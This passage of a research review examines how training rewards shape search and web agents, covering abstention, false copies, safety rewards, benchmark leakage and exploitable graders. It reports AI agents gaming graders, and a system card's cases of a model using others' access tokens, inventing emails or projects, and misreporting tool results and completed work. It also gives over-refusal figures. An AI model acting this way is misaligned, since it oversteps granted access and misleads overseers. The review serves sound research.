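Yang and colleagues tried to repair the search policy in two stages, starting with imitation. A 32B model attempted the training questions, given a note naming the articles that led to the source. The researchers kept attempts that had reached the source before answering, or had searched at least three times before abstaining on a question whose source was missing. They discarded any attempt that mentioned the note or jumped to an article that no earlier result had pointed to. They then removed the note from the remaining 3,582 attempts. Of these, 1,724 were on the unchanged corpus, and 940 showed an agent reaching the source despite false copies.

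The second stage was reinforcement learning on corpora with added copies, edited sources or deleted sources. It used the reward described earlier, which penalises wrong answers and favours right ones backed by the source. The agent also received a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the source and the articles leading to it. This bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't change which choice earns the higher reward.

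The table shows the results for the 7B model. Except in the last column, the corpus contains eight false copies.

| | Switched to the false answer | Reached the source | Right answers | Abstained when the source was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| EM reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| New reward, no imitation | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Imitation only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
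| Both stages | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

Without the imitation stage, the new reward did not help against false copies. The untrained model rarely searched past the first results, so training had few good examples to reinforce. After the imitation stage, the same kind of training cut switching by another 18 points. The two-stage method also reduced switching to 30.4% for the 3B Qwen model and 30.6% for the Llama model.

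The repaired 7B agent reached the source slightly less often than the Search-R1 agent that was forced to search three times (25.8% against 29.5%), but it switched about half as often and gave more right answers. Besides learning to keep searching, it had therefore learned to use the source better when it found it and to accept the copies less readily when it didn't.

Much of the problem remained. The repaired agent answered 27.3% of questions correctly on the unchanged corpus and 16.7% with eight false copies, and it still missed the source in about three quarters of attempts. The 28.9% also averages two test sets. The agent abandoned 19.0% of its correct answers when the same language model had written the false copies for training and testing, and 38.8% when a different model had written the test copies. The second figure is the better guide to how the agent would treat unfamiliar misinformation,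 though it is still well below the untrained model's 60.5%.

Because the repaired agent distrusted copies, it was less accurate than Search-R1 when the copies were true. Eight true copies raised its accuracy to about 44%, while Search-R1 reached 62.5% on one test set and 50.7% on the other. With a filter that discards clusters of similar passages, even the untrained model switched less often than the repaired agent (22.8%). But the filter can't fetch the missing source, and accuracy with it was only 9.4%. Combining the filter with the repaired agent lowered switching to 12.8% and raised accuracy to 19.0%.

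### When the evidence is missing

For another version of the corpus, Yang and colleagues searched repeatedly with the question and the answer, hiding each related passage that revealed the answer, until they found no more. The correct response was then to abstain, which the instructions allowed. The untrained 7B model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of EM training, the share fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

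This is strong evidence that the training caused the loss, because the model, instructions and test questions stayed the same. It also agrees with the earlier derivation that EM favours guessing over abstaining. The drop for the Llama model looks smaller (from 5.0% to 2.8%) because that model hardly abstained before training.

Even before training, however, the 7B model was not good at recognizing when evidence was missing. Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the source was deleted than when it was intact, so the untrained model must have declined roughly 40% of the questions whose source it could have found. The repaired agent was not much better at telling the two cases apart, abstaining on 37.6% of questions with a deleted source and 27.8% with an intact one. The Llama version did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%, respectively.

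Even an agent that abstains indiscriminately keeps some wrong answers from users. On seven ordinary question sets, EM training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 28.8% to 36.5%, but precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell from 41.1% to 37.2%. These averages imply that for every 100 questions, the trained agent gave about 8 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. The EM score reflects only the increase in right answers.

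The instructions used in training matter too. When the source was deleted, the released Search-R1 agent abstained on only 0.2% of the questions with the instructions it was trained with, which don't mention abstaining, and on 36.6% with instructions that allowed it. The second rate is far higher than that of the agent Yang and colleagues trained with instructions allowing abstention. A likely explanation is that Search-R1 rarely abstained during training, so the reward had few abstentions to discourage.

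Other studies also find that rewards for correctness suppress abstention. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained 7B model with ReSearch, a search agent trained from it, on 80 questions. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. The reported accuracy and precision imply that right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong ones from 32 to 36, a better trade-off than in *EchoSpec*. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a simple right-or-wrong reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero. The effect also appears outside search. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could cut refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%.

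### Paying an agent to abstain

The studies agree less about the remedy. The obvious remedy is a fixed reward for abstaining that is smaller than the reward for a right answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this with a 7B model that had not first learned to search by imitating examples. With a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions.

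This is better described as a training collapse than as reward hacking, as they call it, because the agent learned to earn less. An agent that always abstains earns 0.05 per question, while the same model trained without this reward answered 49% of the test questions correctly. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the collapse, because it cancels the size of the abstention reward in any group with no right answer. According to *KARL* (2026), such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining. Once every attempt in a group abstains, the rewards no longer differ, so the model can't learn to start answering again.

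A model first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches did not collapse. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it abstained on 23.9% of questions. Presumably, many of its groups contained a right answer, which made abstaining less rewarding by comparison.

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward, AWA-RL, that depends on the model's ability. Before this training, they measure how often an agent that doesn't abstain gets each question right. If that share is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

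$$r = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a setting they call "courage". With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the agent almost never gets right, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time, and 0.02 on one it gets right nine times in ten. Answering then pays on average when p is above roughly 25%. During training, the program lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less.

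In the model that started with imitation, this raised abstention from 1.2% to 19.2% and precision from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. At a similar abstention rate, a fixed reward gave accuracy about two points lower than AWA-RL with a slightly higher γ. AWA-RL's main advantage over a fixed reward was therefore that it avoided the collapse when training began without imitation.

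Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. When they gave a reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know", a 3B agent gave that answer on 53.1% of questions and its accuracy was 30.6%. Their own method gives the reward only when no attempt in the group is right, and mostly holds it back until accuracy has stopped improving. An agent trained this way said "I don't know" on 16.8% of questions and had an accuracy of 44.8%, almost the same as with ordinary training (45.1%). When they removed the controls that hold the reward back, the agent declined 35.2% of questions and accuracy fell to 37.8%.

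At 7B, an ordinarily trained agent also failed about three quarters of the questions that their agent declined, even with five tries. A similar agent could answer the remaining quarter, so their agent still declined some questions it could have answered.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data has mixed results. In mathematics, Shi and colleagues largely restored appropriate refusals by making 10% of the training data unanswerable. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, the agent that had not first been trained by imitation abstained on 52.2% of ordinary test questions, while the agent that had abstained on 1.8%. The first study counted only correct refusals and the second counted all refusals, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the second study shows that the same mixture of questions can have opposite effects on two versions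 of the same model.

The largest disagreement concerns AWA-RL itself. When Yang and colleagues tested the released agent, it never abstained on questions whose source they had deleted. Its training had allowed 20 turns, but their test allowed only four searches, and in one of their two test sets, 59.6% of attempts ended with the agent trying to run a fifth. The four-search limit therefore looks unfair, though raising it to eight brought abstention to only about 0.5%. The agent also got fewer passages per search than in training. Perhaps it abstains only after a much longer search, or perhaps whether it abstains depends on other details of the original set-up. A test with deleted sources and the full 20 turns would help settle this.

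### Requests that the agent should refuse

Ordinary question sets also contain almost nothing that an agent should refuse, so an exact-match reward does nothing to preserve the refusals a model learned in earlier training. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often after search training, but that the training made those refusals less robust.

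*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful outputs on three collections of harmful requests. The third, WildTeaming, consists of requests written to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the share of responses that an LLM judge marked as harmful.

| | Model without search | Search, untrained | Search, EM-trained | Search, EM and safety rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
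| 7B, Redteaming Resistance | 16.2% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
| 7B, StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| 7B, WildTeaming | 81.7% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 15.6% |
| 3B, Redteaming Resistance | 29.8% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 14.3% |
| 3B, StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| 3B, WildTeaming | 87.0% | 87.5% | 88.6% | 48.9% |

As with the false copies, the reward accounts for only part of the problem. On the first two collections, giving the 7B model a search tool and instructions to use it added about 13 points before any training. Exact-match training then added 3 points on one collection and 9 on the other. For the 3B model, training added about 11 points on each.

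The last column shows the agents that Zhan and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary questions and potentially harmful requests. They still scored answers to the ordinary questions by EM. For the potentially harmful requests, a judge gave unsafe responses a negative score and safe ones a score from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, so offering a safe alternative earned more than a flat refusal. A second, much smaller reward encouraged safe search queries and penalised unsafe ones.

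Adding the safety reward reduced harmful outputs by more than 70% on average across the two models and three collections, compared with EM training alone. The 7B agent's rate fell by 79% to 91%, while the 3B agent's rate on WildTeaming fell by only 45%. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The 7B agent scored 54.9% on TriviaQA with or without the safety reward, and 39.8% against 38.3% on HotpotQA. At least in these models, learning to search did not require a loss of safety.

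Part of the improvement came from searching less. The 7B agent searched on 21.8% of the Redteaming Resistance requests, compared with 72.8% when trained with EM alone. Adding filters to the EM-trained agent helped far less. On the same requests, blocking unsafe queries lowered its harmful outputs from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents lowered them to 31.7%.

The same judge had supplied both the training reward and the test results, so the agent could have learned to satisfy that particular judge. Zhan and colleagues checked this by rescoring the 7B agents with Claude Sonnet 4, which had agreed with human safety labels more often than the first judge (94.3% against 89.1%). Harmful outputs also fell by Claude's scores, for example from 34.5% to 7.2% on the first collection. Claude's scores did not confirm the gain in helpfulness, however. The average helpfulness of safe responses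 on that collection rose from 2.55 to 2.76 out of 4 by the first judge's scores but fell from 2.38 to 2.27 by Claude's.

The agent also refused more requests that only sound harmful. Of 300 such requests, the 7B agent refused 12.1% after the combined training, compared with 1.0% after EM training and 5.4% before any training. Without the reward for helpfulness, it refused 27.3%.

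## Reward shortcuts seen in benchmarks and agents in use

In ordinary benchmark runs, where nobody has planted false copies or deleted a source, agents also get credit for tasks they haven't done, usually because an answer has leaked or the grader has a flaw. These cases show that a shortcut exists, and sometimes that an agent took it, but they rarely include the before-and-after comparison needed to show that the reward caused the behavior.

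### Finding the answer key online

Many benchmark questions are on the public web with their answers, so a search agent can find the answer key instead of working out the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. It means the agent used information the test's designers did not intend it to have, and that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes corrections to the model's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. Anthropic made the corrections after an improved detector found answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

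| | Cases flagged | Still right when re-run | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | not re-run | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | not re-run | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Anthropic marked the flagged single-agent answers wrong. For the multi-agent runs, it blocked the leaks and asked the questions again. The models still got 13 of the 22 right, so marking every flagged answer wrong probably understates a model's ability slightly.

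All four corrections are below one percentage point. However, the single-agent counts are incomplete because they cover only cases that an earlier detector missed, and Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up. The cases come from testing, and the counts don't show whether the models looked for leaked answers or came across them, or whether a reward for correct answers influenced this behavior.

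Blocking known pages does not stop every leak. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the model's search tool blocked a list of sites. Another Claude model then checked every transcript for signs of leaked answers, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. An improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

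Leaks can be far more common on older question sets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's open search agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. A language model judged whether the pages the agent opened gave away the answer.

| Question set | Questions | Answer leaked |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
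| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |

In one attempt, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning. On MedMCQA, it got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were otherwise no easier than the rest, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score of 87.3%. The same agent scored 72.5% without web search, so leaks would explain only about a sixth of its gain from searching.

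Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 for which no suspicious page appeared in the search results (20.8%). But a suspicious page could appear in the results without the agent seeing the answer. The agent saw the answer to only three of the questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points.

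An agent may also see a leaked answer it didn't need. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have made much difference to its score. Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA. PubMedQA's questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed, and finding the source article is arguably what a research agent should do, so much of that 78% may not be a shortcut.

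Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents on a closed collection of documents, publishing full records of the agents' searches and restricting access to benchmark answers, but they did not test these measures. Search-R1 and the studies that followed its recipe already train agents on a closed copy of Wikipedia, which gives them little chance to learn to look for answer keys. The risk is greater when developers train an agent on the live web with published questions. Exact match would give a copied answer full reward, and GRPO would then reinforce the queries that led to it.

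### Credit for doing nothing

Some graders give full marks to an agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this in τ-bench, which tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. The grader compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, and for some tasks also checks for certain words in the agent's replies. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, the correct final state is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing.

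An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that output all the data did slightly better than the one that returned nothing, at 40% and 9.6%, because some tasks require only that a short piece of text appear in the reply.

Exact match gives an agent no reward for declining to answer, even when declining is right. τ-bench has the opposite fault, since it gives a silent agent the same credit as one that looks up the ticket, applies the rules and explains the refusal. If a developer used the airline check as a training reward, an agent that did nothing on every task would average 0.38. Any agent with a lower success rate could raise its reward by doing nothing. It wouldn't necessarily learn to do this, because GRPO would still reinforce its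 occasional successes on the possible tasks. Zhu and colleagues wrote the silent agent to test the grader, so the result doesn't show that any trained agent behaves this way.

They found a similar flaw in WebArena. Some of its tasks have no valid answer, and the language model that judges these tasks accepts an empty reply. WebArena's text matching also ignores anything extra in an answer. Together with other errors by the judge, these flaws led WebArena to overestimate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In one of those errors, the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8 as the total time for a walk followed by a drive, although the reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent had made an ordinary mistake and was not exploiting anything.

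For agents that aren't exploiting the grader, WebArena's scores are probably still too low overall, because the missed successes that Gan and colleagues found outweigh this overestimate. Training agents against the grader could make the scores too high instead.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark developers. One item is to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, which would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

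### Graders that an agent can exploit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for more deliberate exploits. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, find where the grader relies on something the tested agent can influence, and check for eight known types of flaw. The coding agent then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must go through the official test procedure and use only the information and actions a model would have during the test.

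BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including WebArena. WebArena's main weaknesses were that agents could get the reference answers and that its text matching was too loose. The checklist review by Zhu and colleagues had passed WebArena on access to the answers because agents can't open the files that store them. Evidently agents could reach the answers another way, so even a careful manual review can miss a flaw.

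Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and only four repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. They continued with the four better-designed benchmarks, and after three rounds BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or in OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software.

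That is a good result for the repairs, though a different attacker might still find an exploit. The repaired versions also need testing on legitimate solutions, because a grader that rejected every attempt would be impossible to exploit too.

These exploits show what is possible in testing, but no trained web agent produced them. BenchJack had the grader's code, which an agent in training does not have, so the agent may never discover an exploit that takes several unusual steps. It is much more likely to discover that adding text to an answer sometimes raises the reward, because its ordinary attempts already vary in length. The clearest evidence that models exploit graders without being told to comes from programming and similar work. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an evaluation group, that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited graders in more than 30% of test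 runs.

Some later studies, such as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), have replaced the original benchmark with the re-audited WebArena Verified.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a drawback of one of the stricter checks in the corrected version of WebArena. On some tasks, the check looks for a particular request sent by the browser. An agent that does the same job through the site's programming interface never sends that request from the test browser, so the check can't confirm its success. For many tasks, the paper therefore uses WebArena's original checks of the answer or the final state, while keeping the corrected instructions. Requiring a particular request makes false credit harder to get, but as a training reward it would also teach agents to avoid other valid ways of doing the task.

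### Workarounds in training and use

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 unusually covers behaviour during training and in use as well as in tests. The tests included computer tasks that the researchers had made impossible. When the model had to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one with invented details and sent it. When it had to tag an issue in a software project that didn't exist, it created the project and an issue to tag. It also often got around broken web pages by running scripts, although its instructions allowed only the visible interface.

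Opus 4.6 used such workarounds more often than earlier models, and it kept using them even when its instructions discouraged them. Telling the model not to cheat worked better on impossible programming tasks, where it lowered the rate of cheating from 50% to 23%. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the worst shortcuts researchers had planted, such as using someone's login details to get past a sign-in page.

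A grader that checks only the final state could reward these workarounds. If it checks for a tagged issue, an agent that invents one passes, while an agent that reports the problem to the user gets no reward. An outcome reward is therefore a plausible cause of the workarounds, but the tests don't establish that it was. Anthropic's description of its training process names reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback among its methods, but this is too general to show how it scored browsing tasks.

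The evidence from training comes from an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts. In some, the model misreported what a tool had returned, claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called, or invented data such as stock prices. In others, it declared a programming task finished because some of the tests had passed. A judge that relies on the agent's account would reward many of these claims. But the review did not link the claims to any particular reward or separate web tasks from other work. Anthropic also notes that much of this behaviour was still changing as training continued.

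Similar things happened when Anthropic's staff used the model, which sometimes pursued its assigned tasks by means that nobody had approved. In one case, it had to submit a code change but wasn't logged in, so it found and used another person's access token. In another, it needed information from an internal knowledge base that it had no tool to search, so it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to ask a bot in a public channel.

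Evidence from public use is mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of the work it had completed more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in conversations that users had rated or the company's safety filters had flagged. But when both models answered again in older conversations where another Claude model had done this, Opus 4.6 did it less often than Opus 4.5. Neither comparison was specific to search or shopping.

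### What shopping agents buy

A shopping agent can meet every stated requirement and still choose for poor reasons. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how a product's position and labels affect what leading commercial models buy in a test environment called ACES. Position had a large effect that varied between models. An "Overall Pick" label greatly increased a product's chance of being chosen, and a "Sponsored" label reduced it. Choices also shifted when a company upgraded its model, so a seller's listing that works with one version may not work with the next.

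*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, whether they were looking for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. Agents were also vulnerable to manipulation.

A reward like WebShop's would not capture most of these effects. Suppose a customer wants waterproof sneakers for less than 90 dollars. The first pair in the results costs 85 dollars and has an "Overall Pick" label. The fifth costs 60 dollars and has better reviews. If both pairs meet all the requirements, buying either one earns a reward of 1.

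| What the agent does | WebShop-type reward |
|---|---|
| Buys the first matching product when a cheaper one also matches | Full |
| Follows a label when a better-reviewed product also matches | Full |
| Rejects a matching sponsored product and buys a dearer match within the price limit | Full |
| Believes a seller's false claim | Full, if the simulator's data repeat the claim |
| Buys the first product although it lacks a required feature | Reduced |

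The first four rows are omissions in the reward rather than reward hacking, because the agent earns no extra reward by choosing badly. When every purchase in a GRPO group earns 1, the update doesn't change which products the agent tends to pick. A model that tended to pick the first product before training will probably still do so afterwards.

Training could also strengthen the preference. A search engine tries to put the best matches first, so an agent that buys from the top of the list will often be right and will save steps. This would fit with the shorter attempts seen after training in WebShop. But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested finished commercial models, so its results can't show which part of training produced their choices. Its comparison with people suggests the preference could also come from the human-written text the models learned from, because rankings and endorsements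 sway human shoppers in the same direction.

Researchers could test whether the reward contributes to position bias by shuffling the search results and comparing an agent's choices before and after WebShop training. Also shuffling the results during training would stop position from predicting the reward. A small bonus for the cheapest full match would give the agent a reason to compare prices, but it would reward the wrong choice for customers who would rather pay more for a better-reviewed product.

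*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes public dashboards that show how strongly each model responds to a product's position, labels and features. The dashboards would help people choose an agent, but they would change what it buys only if developers acted on the results.
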